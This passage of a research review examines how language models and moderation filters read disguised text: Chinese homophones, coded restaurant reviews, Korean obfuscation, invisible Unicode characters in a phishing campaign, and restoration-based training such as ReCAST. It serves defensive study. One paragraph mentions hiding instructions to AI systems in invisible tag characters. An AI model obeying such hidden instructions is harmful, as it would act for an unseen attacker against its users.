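More reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's overall score from 5.0% at the lowest setting to 26.7% at the highest, but hardly changed its score on puzzles that required finding a rule. Hong and colleagues chose ten puzzles and told three models the central rule of each, without giving away the answer. This hint raised overall accuracy from 12.2% to 51.1%. On the puzzles that required finding a rule, accuracy rose from zero to 85.2%, although the experiment included only three of these. A hint about how to represent the puzzle,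 without the rule, raised overall accuracy only to 16.7%.

The failed attempts somewhat resemble the "African drum" mistake. Models often found a rule that explained some of the examples and answered without testing it on the others, or chose a word that suited the puzzle's theme. In the successful attempts, they wrote down several possible rules and used every example to eliminate the wrong ones.

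These puzzles are much harder than disguised messages, so low scores on them don't mean models would do as badly on disguised messages. But in both cases, finding a rule is a different task from applying one. Restoring a new homophone for WeChat requires only a familiar rule, and a model that reasons through pinyin has a good chance of doing it. If a sender invents a new kind of disguise, the model has the harder task of working out what the rule is.

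Tools are most useful once the model knows which rule applies. An ordinary program that converts characters to pinyin and looks up the result in a list of idioms would solve nearly all of Yue and colleagues' idiom puzzles in a fraction of a second. A moderation system could use the same method to find known phrases such as 加微信, with far less computation than having a model reason about every message. Lookalike and split characters need different tools, so the system would still have to identify the kind of disguise in each message.

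## Do results on constructed disguises hold for what people actually send?

Researchers made most of the disguises described so far by running plain text through a program. This lets them score a restoration against the original and compare several disguises of the same message. Wang and colleagues point out that many evaluations vary the type of disguise, its location and the messages at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. Constructed disguises are also safer, since the invented addresses in RiskChainBench can't lead anyone to a real gambling site.

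Real examples are also hard to find, while a program can make thousands in the time it takes to find one. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, read 5,391 Chinese reviews of US restaurants and found only 19 (0.35%) that hid their meaning in a code.

A program that disguises text produces only what its rules allow. A rule that looks up characters with the same pinyin will find 薇 for 微, but people also swap similar sounds, such as z and zh, or n and l, which speakers of some dialects don't distinguish. They make jokes that depend on a shared background, give ordinary words new meanings, and change their habits over time. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) describes how the earliest filters compared comments with a list of banned words, such as 傻瓜 ("fool"), and how abuse has since moved from direct insults towards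 homophones, metaphors and code names.

### Real comments disguised by sound

*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on comments that people had posted on Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social platform. The dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, has 500 comments with four kinds of sound-based disguise. In 352 of them, characters replace other characters, as in 沸物 ("boiling stuff") for 废物 ("worthless trash"), both pronounced fèiwù. Another 87 use Latin letters, such as the initials SB for a common insult. In 32, a digit stands for a syllable, as in 3子 (sānzi) for 傻子 (shǎzi, "idiot"). The other 29 combine these methods.

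Half of the comments are offensive. The other half contain the same kinds of substitution but are harmless jokes or typing errors, such as 我不李姐 (literally "I not Miss Li") for "I don't understand". A model therefore can't do well by flagging every comment that contains a substitution.

Three native speakers labelled each comment as offensive or harmless. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.815, compared with 0.333 for the labels in Wang and colleagues' moderation test. The task was easier, with two labels instead of four, and Guo and colleagues had already removed comments that were unclear without context. They also reworded some of the longer comments for copyright reasons, so the collection is slightly tidier than what people post.

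The table gives results for four of the seven models. "Step by step" means the researchers instructed the model to reason before answering, and "pinyin" means they supplied the comment's pinyin, without tones, alongside the text.

| Model and instructions | Offensive comments caught (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 136 | 19 | 0.672 |
| QwQ-32B | 143 | 34 | 0.670 |
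| Qwen2.5-32B | 131 | 37 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 101 | 20 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pinyin | 145 | 39 | 0.668 |
| GPT-4o | 109 | 6 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 93 | 6 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o, pinyin | 125 | 9 | 0.651 |

The best F1, o3-mini's 0.672, is barely above the 0.667 that comes from labelling every comment offensive. This comparison slightly understates the models' performance, because F1 doesn't count harmless comments that are correctly let through. o3-mini classified 73.4% of all the comments correctly, compared with 50% for labelling every comment offensive. But it still missed 114 of the 250 offensive comments, and GPT-4o missed more than half.

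Comments in which writers swapped characters for other characters were by far the hardest. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.574 on them but 0.891 on those with Latin letters. Abbreviations such as SB are established and vary little, so a model can recognise them, whereas a writer who swaps characters has many more substitutes to choose from. The groups with digits and mixed methods are too small to say much about.

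### Why pinyin helped here but not before

When Guo and colleagues asked five models to reason step by step, every model's F1 fell, by 0.046 to 0.082. The scores of the two larger Qwen models fell partly because they flagged fewer comments. Qwen2.5-32B caught 30 fewer offensive comments but also flagged 17 fewer harmless ones. GPT-4o missed more offensive comments without flagging fewer harmless ones.

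One comment, 大厦避风了, literally means "this building is sheltered from the wind", but read aloud it sounds much like the Chinese for "this idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o was told that the text might contain homophones. It first called the sentence an ordinary description without insults or vulgarity, and only then wrote that it had found no offensive homophones. In its reasoning, it expanded on the literal reading and never tested another.

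Pinyin had the opposite effect. With it, GPT-4o caught 16 more offensive comments and wrongly flagged three more harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B caught 14 more and wrongly flagged two more. Both did better than with the ordinary instructions and came close to the reasoning models.

Results on HomoP-CN, the homophone collection that Ma and colleagues built, seem to show the opposite. Supplying pinyin left the two larger models' scores unchanged and lowered those of the two small ones, while the most helpful prompts included examples of a person's reasoning. The two studies disagree less about reasoning than they appear to, because a bare request to reason in steps helped only one of the four models on HomoP-CN, and Qwen2.5-7B, the only model given such a request in both studies, got worse in both. Showing models how to reason about sound did help on HomoP-CN, but Guo and colleagues didn't try that.

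The disagreement about pinyin is real, and is better explained by the choice of models. It can't come from a difference between real and constructed disguises, because the homophones in both studies came from social media. Ma and colleagues gave pinyin to two reasoning models, which can write it out for themselves, and to two small models, which may not know how to use it. Guo and colleagues gave it to two fairly large models that answer at once. In the idiom experiment by Yue and colleagues, models that answered at once had much to gain from going through pinyin. Xiao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since pinyin helped GPT-4o on homophones but didn't help most of the smaller models.

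The tasks also differed. Ma and colleagues asked for the original word, which already indicated that the answer lay in the sound. Guo and colleagues asked only whether a comment was offensive, which a model could answer without using the sound. Leaving out the tones may also have helped, because 厦 (shà, "building") and 傻 (shǎ, "stupid") then both become "sha". No model received pinyin in both studies, so the evidence can't separate these explanations, although the one about the models has the most support from other experiments.

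### Restaurant reviews in code

Some Chinese-speaking customers write bad reviews on Google Maps that look harmless or even friendly to the owner. In the example that gave Wan and colleagues' paper its title, a reviewer wrote "Newspaper eat" in English. In Chinese, newspaper is 报 (bào) and eat is 吃 (chī), and together they sound like 不好吃 (bù hǎo chī), "not tasty", said quickly. A reader has to translate the words back into Chinese, say them aloud and hear the missing syllable.

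The researchers built their collection, CodedLang, from the coded reviews in their first reading and 23 more that had appeared in news reports or on social media. They made a dictionary of the coded expressions and searched about 118,000 Chinese reviews for them. They added any new expressions from the coded reviews they confirmed to the dictionary, and repeated the search until it produced nothing new. They also searched for the homophones from HomoP-CN. CodedLang contains 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded.

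The method can find a new code only if it appears in a review with a known one, or if the translation software fails on it and leaves pinyin in the English version, so the most inventive disguises are probably missing. Even so, 111 of the 184 different expressions occurred only once. The most common, 滴 for the grammatical particle 的, occurred 102 times and mostly just makes the text sound cute.

About 87% of the category labels were for codes based on sound, and only 34 of 961 were for codes based on the look of a character. The homophones in the search dictionary may partly explain this imbalance, and spammers facing an automatic filter may choose different codes from diners avoiding an angry owner. Still, the counts suggest that split characters, which Wang and colleagues tested in detail, matter less in some settings than the research attention they receive would imply. The motive isn't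 limited to Chinese, since Wan and colleagues cite earlier work on Korean reviewers who disguised their reviews so that only other Koreans could read them.

Five models classified each review by whether it contained coded language. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1, 0.78, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.77 and GPT-5-mini at 0.74. The two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.56 and 0.46.

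A smaller share of flags would be right on ordinary reviews, where codes are much rarer than in the collection. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of those it flagged were really coded. If these figures cover all 7,744 reviews, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded ones. Among 10,000 ordinary restaurant reviews, about 35 would be coded. The model would find 28 of them and wrongly flag about 310 others, so about one flag in twelve would be right. The true share may be higher, because roughly a fifth of the uncoded reviews in the collection came from searches for suspicious expressions and were probably harder than average to classify.

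Wan and colleagues also asked the models to guess how many stars each reviewer had given. This experiment comes closest to a paired test on real disguises, because the models received the same reviews both as written and with the coded expressions put into plain words using the researchers' dictionary. In a third version, the researchers replaced each coded expression with a marker meaning "unknown". The table shows the mean squared error, in which a guess one star off counts as 1 and a guess two stars off counts as 4.

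| Model | Uncoded reviews | Coded reviews | Same reviews, decoded | Same reviews, code blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.27 | 1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

All five models made larger errors on coded reviews than on uncoded ones, but the disguise explains only part of the gap. Decoding removed most of the gap for GPT-5-mini and none of it for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 must have got some meaning from the codes, because its error rose sharply when they were blanked out. Its extra errors on coded reviews seem to come from something else about those reviews, or from a dictionary that sometimes gave the wrong meaning. The two small models made smaller errors when the codes were blanked out than when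 they were left in, presumably because the models took them literally.

### When no character needs repair

Some codes in the reviews are hard to undo even when every symbol is known. One reviewer wrote 铁🍔🍔 for 铁憨憨, a teasing phrase for a silly person. 憨 (hān) sounds like 汉 (hàn), the first character of 汉堡 ("hamburger"), but no table of sounds or shapes connects a hamburger to silliness. Another reviewer used a string of emojis to say that the ginger was like ginseng. Wan and colleagues themselves found some codes of this kind difficult to interpret.

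Slang may not alter any characters. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), a study of new Chinese slang, lists 小仙女 ("little fairy"), which can be a sneer at women, and 落榜美术生 ("art student who failed the entrance exam"), which means Hitler. Both phrases are spelled correctly, so there is nothing to restore. Understanding them requires knowledge of how a particular group uses them, and if a phrase is recent, that usage may be newer than the model's training data. The system in the study therefore lets the model search the web. The model is instructed to pick out a phrase whenever the context suggests an insult, even if the phrase's meaning is uncertain.

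Criminal markets have had the same problem for longer. *How to Learn Klingon Without a Dictionary*, a study of the words illegal traders use to hide their business, explains that traders either change the meaning of ordinary words or alter existing jargon. Investigators then have to infiltrate the group to learn what the words mean. Undoing an alteration to jargon recovers only the original jargon, which is itself a disguise.

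The surrounding text can help with such terms, and so can a record of what they mean. In *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, Song, Jang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of drug slang to judge terms by context rather than by the words themselves, so that it could also catch terms it had never met. It clearly beat word-based methods on two human-labelled datasets. In separate work from the emoticon study, Jiang and co-authors (2026) published ADVJARGON and built a detection system, JADE. According to Liu and colleagues, ADVJARGON contains disguised jargon from real use and links each variant to its standard form. These links supply the known originals that real data usually lack, although a standard form can itself be a code word that an outsider wouldn't understand.

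### A simple disguise, millions of times a day

Microsoft (2026) described the largest recent case of real disguised text, a phishing campaign (mass fraudulent email) that offered business loans and credit. The sender put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" and used no wordplay.

The character comes from Unicode's tags block, whose characters mirror ordinary Latin letters, digits and punctuation but are normally invisible. Security researchers had made the block well known by using it to hide instructions to AI systems in text that looks normal to people. Microsoft was searching email for such hidden instructions when it found the campaign. An early version of the search also caught innocent messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which include tag characters.

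The mail program draws nothing for the tag character between "fun" and "ding", so the reader sees a whole word. A filter that searches the stored text for "funding" finds no match, because the tag character comes where the d should be. A filter based on a language model may also have trouble, because the character breaks up the word's usual tokens. Removing the invisible characters first solves both problems, and so does reading the words from an image of the message.

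On 8 February 2026, the search matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and on 11 February more than 2.3 million. Volume peaked on 26 February. Around that time, weekday totals ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million, and Sunday totals fell almost to zero. By late March, weekday totals had dropped by about 80%, and the technique largely disappeared after 15 May. About 96% of the matches came from the campaign. The figures include messages containing the characters whether or not those messages got past the filters.

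More than 99% of the messages triggered Microsoft protections unrelated to the invisible characters, including checks on the sender, the links and the sending computer. We can infer little from this about how well a program could read the text. A benchmark that supplies only the text leaves out most of the evidence a mail filter uses, so a poor score on one doesn't mean that the messages would get through. The remaining messages, less than 1% of 2.37 million, could still number almost 24,000 in a day.

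The campaign began before its messages used tag characters and continued after they stopped using them. Microsoft gives no reason for the change, so there is no proof that better filtering caused it. A test built from February's messages would have been a poor match for June's.

### How well constructed tests predict real performance

Constructed disguises can be harder to read than real ones. The phishing emails contained a single kind of invisible character in selected words, while Zhuo and colleagues inserted up to three after every letter. Real disguises can also be harder, as the hamburgers show. A score on constructed text can therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how well a model reads real disguises.

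*PhonoThink* tested models on both real internet homophones and artificial disguises. GPT-4o scored about 19 points lower on the real homophones, while Qwen2.5-7B, before its extra training, scored slightly higher on them. The constructed tests therefore put the two models in the right order but exaggerated the gap between them.

Judging whether a message is offensive shows a similar pattern once the scores are on the same scale. Guo and colleagues report an F1 of 0.597 for GPT-4o on real disguises, counting offensive comments only. Xiao and colleagues report 0.727 for it on constructed homophones, but that is a macro-F1, which also counts harmless comments. Guo and colleagues' results work out to a macro-F1 of about 0.683, so most of the apparent gap between real and constructed disguises comes from the difference in scoring. The remaining 0.044 could easily come from the choice of messages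 or the wording of the instructions.

Constructed tests are probably good enough for choosing between a strong model and a weak one, at least for disguises based on sound. They are much less useful for estimating how many messages a platform will miss, and they hardly cover slang or private jokes.

A better estimate would need three versions of each message: the original post, a plain version written by people who understand the code, and a program's disguise of that plain version. Comparing one model's judgements of the first two would measure the effect of the real disguise, and comparing its judgements of the first and third would show how well the program imitated that disguise. Guo and colleagues have only the first version, and Xiao and colleagues have only the other two. Wan and colleagues have the first two but used them to predict star ratings.

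## Does training a model to restore text protect it against new disguises?

Senders change their disguises, so a defence has to work on messages its designers haven't seen. The easiest case is a new message with a familiar disguise, such as another advertisement containing 薇信. A message can also combine familiar disguises in a new way, or use one that wasn't in the training data. Most published results concern the easiest case.

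Developers have four main defences against disguised text. They can use fixed rules to convert altered characters back to a standard form, or build a model that reads characters or bytes instead of larger tokens. They can also have one model restore each message before another judges it. Finally, they can use restoration only as a training exercise, so that the finished classifier reads the disguised message directly.

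### Fixed rules

Normalisation replaces each variant of a character with one standard form before the model reads the text. Unicode defines a version that converts decorative letters to plain ones, which helped one tokenizer in the earlier experiments. Developers can add their own rules, such as deleting invisible characters inside words or replacing the Cyrillic "а" with the Latin one.

Where a rule applies, it gives a guarantee that training can't. Let n be the normalisation and f the classifier. If n produces the same output for a plain message x and its disguised version t(x), then

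f(n(t(x))) = f(n(x))

for any classifier f, because f receives identical input in both cases.

But merging characters also destroys information. Converting all Chinese text to pinyin without tones would undo every exact homophone substitution, including those nobody has used yet. Yang and colleagues point out, however, that it would also turn both 打人 ("hit someone") and 大人 ("adult") into "da ren", and a moderation system has to distinguish them. A rule for Cyrillic lookalikes would turn the Russian word for litter into the English "cop". Fixed rules therefore suit characters that have no ordinary use in the surrounding text, unlike 薇, which also appears in plant names and personal names. Somebody also has to write each rule, and a lookalike missing from the table won't be converted.

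### Models that read characters or bytes

Altıntaş and colleagues found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors. Smaller tokens reduce this problem, and a model that reads bytes has no fixed vocabulary.

Google built such a model for Perspective API, the moderation tool that missed so many hateful emojis in 2021. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model learns to group bytes during training. At each position, it considers blocks of one to four bytes, scores each block size and blends the blocks according to their scores. It then halves the sequence length to save time.

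The test used English comments in which a program replaced letters at random. An "a" could become "4", "@" or "/\", and vowels could disappear. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Without extra training, every model got worse as the program replaced more letters, but the byte-based model did best at every level from 10% to 50%. After training on comments with 30% of their letters replaced, the byte-based model regained its original AUC of 0.860. A model with a fixed vocabulary recovered only to 0.845, which was 0.021 below its score on plain text. The training and test comments used the same table of substitutions, so the models recovered on a kind of disguise they had seen in training.

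Reading bytes helps less with Chinese homophones, since the bytes of 微 and 薇 don't indicate that the two characters sound alike. RoCBert, a Chinese model also from 2022, addresses this by including each character's sound and shape. Huang and colleagues trained it for their 2026 test of disguised text messages, and it classified 79.1% correctly. A general model about 90 times its size, which they trained only on messages and their categories, classified 75.8% correctly.

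Later work has mostly adapted general-purpose language models instead. Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. This also affects research, because many studies use its scores to measure toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure in *Bye Bye Perspective API*.

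### Restoring the message first

A language model can use context to undo disguises that no fixed rule covers. In a restore-then-classify pipeline, one model writes out the plain message and a second model judges the result. People can inspect the restored text, which helps when a user appeals against a decision. However, the first model passes its mistakes on to the second.

Let q be the share of messages that the first model restores well enough, a the classifier's accuracy on those messages, and b its accuracy on the rest. Then

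pipeline accuracy = qa + (1 − q)b

If the first model restores 90% of messages well, and the classifier is correct on 90% of those and 50% of the others, the pipeline is correct 86% of the time. A better classifier would be correct on more of the well-restored messages, but it can do little about the others if the restored text no longer contains the evidence. In the moderation experiments, for example, GPT-5.5 rebuilt a derogatory term as "raise women", which looked harmless.

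Bad restorations are often fluent, so nothing in the text signals the error to the classifier. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, trained models to restore disguised Korean and found that only 1% of the outputs still contained altered characters. When the models made mistakes, they usually produced ordinary Korean with invented content.

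One remedy is to give the classifier both the disguised text and an interpretation of it. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for English comments in which a language model suggests what a disguised comment might mean and points out signs of abuse. A smaller detector then combines these notes with the comment itself. Removing the notes lowered the detector's average accuracy from 86.5% to 82.0%.

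### Restoration as a training exercise

ReCAST (Huang et al., September 2026) doesn't need the extra model when the system is in use. A large "teacher" model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), helps prepare the training material for a "student", Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters).

In the first stage, the student learns to write a full analysis of each message. It lists every disguised phrase with its plain form and the type of disguise, restores the whole message, and assigns it to one of four categories: fraud, gambling, pornography or benign. For 加薇信, the list would pair 薇信 with 微信 and label the change a homophone. In the second stage, the student learns to output only the category for 90% of the examples. For the other 10%, it still writes the full analysis, so that it keeps that ability. In use, the student outputs only the category.

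The training set has 30,000 examples. People labelled and restored some of them by hand. For the rest, the teacher wrote ordinary messages modelled on samples and then disguised them, making at most two versions of each. Huang and colleagues also added disguised messages that the teacher had misclassified, with corrections by human annotators. The test set has 1,000 real text messages, split about evenly among four categories. People labelled all of them, and the teacher had no access to them while preparing the training data.

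In the table, "risky messages flagged" is the share of fraud, gambling and pornography messages that a system assigned to any of those three categories. False alarms are benign messages that it assigned to one of them.

| Method | Accuracy | Risky messages flagged | False alarms | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, no training for the task | 62.8% | 69.5% | 16.0% | 0.65 s |
| Student, trained on categories only | 75.8% | 79.2% | 6.8% | 0.67 s |
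| The same, with 20,000 more disguised examples | 80.6% | 85.1% | 6.4% | 0.68 s |
| Restore, then classify | 83.4% | 86.2% | 2.8% | 1.42 s |
| ReCAST | 86.6% | 89.5% | 2.8% | 0.71 s |
| Teacher, no training for the task | 92.2% | 94.1% | 2.4% | not reported |

ReCAST beat the model trained on extra disguised examples by 6.0 points, even though that model trained on 50,000 examples and ReCAST on 30,000, so more exposure to disguised text can't explain the whole gain. The results varied little when Huang and colleagues repeated the training from four random starting points.

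The 3.2-point lead over the pipeline is less convincing. The pipeline's classifier was the model trained only on categories, which had learned from the original messages but had to judge restored ones. The pipeline's restoring model had also trained without the lists of disguised phrases. A better-matched classifier might close some of the gap in accuracy, but the pipeline would still need to run two models. With 256 requests at once on a single Nvidia H100 chip, the pipeline took 6.7 seconds to process the test set and ReCAST took 3.0.

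Huang and colleagues note that ReCAST recovers about 94% of the teacher's accuracy. But it made about 1.7 times as many errors, with 13.4% of its answers wrong compared with 7.8% of the teacher's. The teacher also had no special training for this task. A much larger model is therefore a serious alternative to training a small one to restore text, if a platform can afford to run it at least on doubtful messages.

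### Which parts of the training mattered

Huang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The version they used for this comparison scored 86.4%. Accuracy fell to 84.5% without the repeated analyses in the second stage, and to 82.9% with the first stage alone. It fell to 84.1% when they mixed both kinds of exercise at random throughout training, so the order made some difference.

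They then removed material from the first stage, again without running the second stage. Leaving out the restored messages lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 78.6%. Leaving out the lists of disguised phrases lowered it to 73.8%, slightly below the model trained on categories only. The lists give each phrase in both disguised and plain form, so the student apparently benefited more from these short pairs than from rewriting whole messages.

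Such pairs could teach the student the general rule that characters with the same sound can replace one another, or only that 薇信 means 微信. Either lesson would raise the score on a test of familiar disguises, but only the general rule would help with new homophones.

The student kept most of its ability to restore text after the second stage. On 200 disguised messages from the test set, it identified exactly the right set of altered phrases in 92.0% of cases after the first stage and 89.0% after the second. The character-level edit distance rose from 3.5% to 4.9% of the text. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the messages it restored correctly were also the ones it classified correctly. Such an overlap would be more direct evidence that restoration helps it classify messages. They also removed web addresses or replaced them with placeholders, so these figures don't measure how well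 it would restore a web address.

### When the disguise itself counts as evidence

A classifier can also get better at catching disguised messages by treating disguise itself as a sign of risk. In the ReCAST test, nearly all the risky messages contain a disguise, while no benign message contains a deliberate one. A rule that flagged every disguised message would therefore score very well on this test.

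This shortcut can't explain all of ReCAST's accuracy. A system that recognised every disguise but guessed between fraud, gambling and pornography would classify about half the messages correctly (all of the benign quarter and a third of the rest). In one run, ReCAST flagged 673 of the 750 risky messages and put 621 of those (92%) in the right category. It evidently used the content, though the undisguised words in a message may often be enough to reveal its topic.

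The false-alarm rate of 2.8% doesn't settle whether the student learned the shortcut. It represents seven of 250 benign messages, mostly genuine notices from banks and securities firms. With so few messages, the true rate for similar traffic could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.7%. The benign messages do include typing errors and traditional characters, so ReCAST at least doesn't flag every irregularity. But they include no jokes between friends that use homophones and no shop advertisements decorated with emojis. Huang and colleagues also don't say how many harmless messages they disguised for training. If the program disguised all four categories equally often, the student had little reason to learn the shortcut.

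Yang and colleagues' results show how a low false-alarm rate can mislead. Fine-tuning had made GPT-4o-mini flag far more harmless sentences, and using 20 or 40 disguised examples instead of ten did not help. As an alternative to fine-tuning, they put ten examples of each disguise, with explanations, into the instructions. This raised detection of toxic messages with split characters from 59.0% to 87.1%, a much larger effect than the general warning had in the moderation experiments. False alarms rose only from 2.7% to 4.0%.

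Native speakers who checked the model's explanations found that it had misinterpreted 73% of the split-character messages they examined, although those numbers alone make the examples in the instructions seem to have solved the problem. The disguised sentences in the benchmark are all toxic, so a model could flag sentences just for being disguised, without understanding them, and still produce few false alarms on the rest.

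The most direct remedy is to disguise harmless text as well. Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this with English comments in *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* to remove the shortcut. Lee and colleagues applied the same disguises to neutral and toxic Korean sentences in their dataset, KOTOX, so a classifier could not use the presence of a disguise to identify the toxic ones. After training on plain sentences only, the best of their three classifiers had an F1 of 95.1 out of 100 on plain text and 53.7 on disguised text. After training on disguised sentences of both kinds, it scored 96.3 and 89.6, so it learned to handle these disguises without getting worse on plain text.

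### Lightly and heavily disguised Korean

Korean is useful to compare with Chinese because its alphabet groups letters into square syllable blocks. Writers can change a letter within a block or the look of the whole block. For example, 멍멍이 ("doggy") becomes 댕댕이 because 멍 and 댕 look similar, and 눈물 ("tears") becomes 롬곡 when turned upside down.

Lee and colleagues derived 17 rules from real online text and sorted them into five classes. They applied two, three or four rules to each of 2,294 pairs of neutral and toxic sentences, producing 6,882 disguised pairs. The table gives the share of sentences that a small classifier, HateBERT, misclassified after training on these disguises. A sentence counts under every class of rule applied to it.

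| Class of disguise | Example of a change | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A consonant replaced by a similar-sounding one | 27% |
| Appearance | Lookalike or rotated characters | 29% |
| Other scripts and languages | "Don't go" spelled in Korean letters | 29% |
| Structure | Moved spaces or reordered syllables | 35% |
| Added symbols | Hearts, brackets and emoticons | 36% |

Added symbols caused the classifier to make the most errors, yet the models that Lee and colleagues trained to restore text removed them almost perfectly. This suggests that a disguise can disrupt classification even when it is easy to undo, though the comparison is rough because the classifier and the restoring models were different. Restoration was hardest when a rule replaced letters with foreign symbols, added a vowel sound or substituted a foreign word, because each leaves several possible originals.

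KOTOX also provides a test of transfer from light to heavy disguise. One way to express the result is as a share of the possible gain. Let N be a model's score on some disguise after training on plain text only, S its score after training on that same disguise, and O its score after training on other disguises. Then

transfer = (O − N) ÷ (S − N)

A transfer value of 0 means that training on other disguises did not help, and 1 means that it helped as much as training on the right one. On sentences with four rules, HateBERT's F1 was 63.0 after training on plain text, 66.3 after training on sentences with two rules, and 68.2 after training on sentences with four. Transfer was therefore about 0.64, but the exact value is uncertain because F1 varied by around 3 points across repeated runs of the four-rule training.

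The result shows that a model can apply what it learns from simple disguises to more complicated combinations. But the lightly and heavily disguised sentences use the same 17 rules, so the result doesn't show what happens when a sender invents a new rule.

Lee and colleagues also collected 144 real disguised reviews. For this comparison, they measured restoration with chrF, which scores the overlap of short character sequences from 0 to 100. Training on KOTOX raised Qwen2.5's score from 15.3 to 36.3 on constructed disguises and from 11.4 to 22.0 on the real reviews, a gain about half as large. Native speakers averaged 82.1 on constructed disguises. The real reviews came from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps, which had also supplied examples for the rules, so they hardly test restoration on an unfamiliar platform.

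### Leaving a disguise out of training

The ReCAST paper has no comparable test of new disguises. Its validation and test messages come from different months, which reduces the risk that both contain the same advertisements. But the training data cover every type of disguise in the paper's taxonomy, as well as mixtures of types. One caption mentions "perturbation analyses", but neither the main text nor the appendices report results on a type left out of training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may not fully carry over to changing disguises.

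Kang and colleagues provide the clearest test of this kind, in English. Their collection uses nine disguises, including inserted symbols, repeated letters, missing letters, lookalikes and abbreviations. Two of the nine leave the words alone and add distracting text or a claim of authority, so they don't count as disguised text in this report. The researchers kept only examples that a detector had missed, which makes the collection harder than a random sample of disguised comments. Perspective API classified 64.7% of the comments correctly and OpenAI's moderation tool 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

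In the 2026 study, Kang and colleagues trained a separate detector on each disguise and tested it on the other eight. Each detector did well on its own disguise, but accuracy dropped on almost all the others, often to the level of guessing. A detector trained on all nine averaged 85.9%. Training on one disguise therefore gave little protection against the others, at least for these small models, each with about 2,600 training examples.

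Tao and colleagues found a more encouraging result for random noise. They corrupted a tenth of the text and measured how much a model's output shifted. Training on text with missing words reduced the shift caused by wrong characters from 0.30 to 0.17, the same reduction as training on wrong characters. But Kang and colleagues' result is more relevant to moderation, because they measured whether models judged deliberately disguised text correctly, rather than whether output stayed stable under random errors.

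Neither study trained its models to restore text. The closest evidence on restoration comes from Ma and colleagues' *PhonoThink* experiment, in which training on artificial homophones helped only a little with real ones from the internet. Both kinds of homophone disguise text through sound, so the result gives little reason to expect that learning them would help a model with split characters.

Kang and colleagues propose retraining quickly when a new disguise appears. Their system, ContiGuard, learns one disguise after another and trains again on a few old examples each time, so that learning about inserted symbols doesn't make it worse at handling lookalikes. It averaged 86.5% after all nine disguises, compared with 78.3% for a detector that trained on them in sequence without this review. With a fifth of the usual data, roughly 500 examples, learning a new disguise took about nine minutes.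 This shortens the time a new disguise works, but somebody still has to notice it and label the examples.

The system also beat the best earlier detector on NoisyHate, a collection of comments disguised by people rather than by a program. It did better there after training on 20% to 60% of the constructed examples than after training on all of them. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the milder disguises in NoisyHate, but longer training may also have fitted the detector too closely to the way their program disguises text.

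### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would repeat the ReCAST comparison with whole families of disguise left out of training. Researchers could group the types by how a reader undoes them, such as by using sound, shape or character parts, or by removing added symbols. They would then leave out one family and train four models: one on categories only, one with extra disguised examples, a restore-then-classify pipeline and ReCAST. The pipeline's classifier should train on restored text. All four should get the same messages, with harmless ones disguised as often as risky ones. Repeating this for each family would show whether the result depends on which one is left out.

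To leave a family of disguises out of training, the researchers would have to remove it from mixed disguises too, and check that the teacher's examples don't contain it. They can't remove it from the student's original training data, which for a model like Qwen3.5-9B probably includes many instances of 薇信. The test should therefore include at least one newly invented disguise that people can read without instructions.

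Each message should appear in plain form, with a familiar disguise, and with the one missing from training, so that the researchers can measure retention as well as accuracy. Human readers should attempt the same messages for comparison. A six-point gap between two models could easily be chance with 100 messages for each missing family, but would be fairly clear with 1,000.

The key result would be ReCAST's lead over the model trained with extra disguised examples, which is 6.0 points on familiar disguises. If the lead stayed about the same on the disguise families left out of training, restoration training would have taught the student something general about reading altered text. If the lead disappeared, restoration training would still be worth using against known disguises, but a platform would need to keep collecting new ones and retraining. If the student missed fewer harmful messages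 but raised more false alarms on disguised harmless text, that would suggest it had learned the shortcut instead.

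## How well do models judge a risky web page once they have the right address?

Many disguised messages exist only to bring readers to a website, so a moderator who has restored the address still has to decide whether the site breaks the rules. The second part of RiskChainBench tests that decision separately. It takes the same ten models to the right website every time, even when they failed to restore its address, so their reading of the message can't affect the score.

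Liu and colleagues made offline copies of 600 real websites chosen from a pool of 2,500. The copies keep the original text, layout, redirects and responses to clicks. Local substitutes replace payments, accounts and anything else unsafe to reproduce. At most eight sites come from any one family of related hosts, so a single large operator can't dominate the test.

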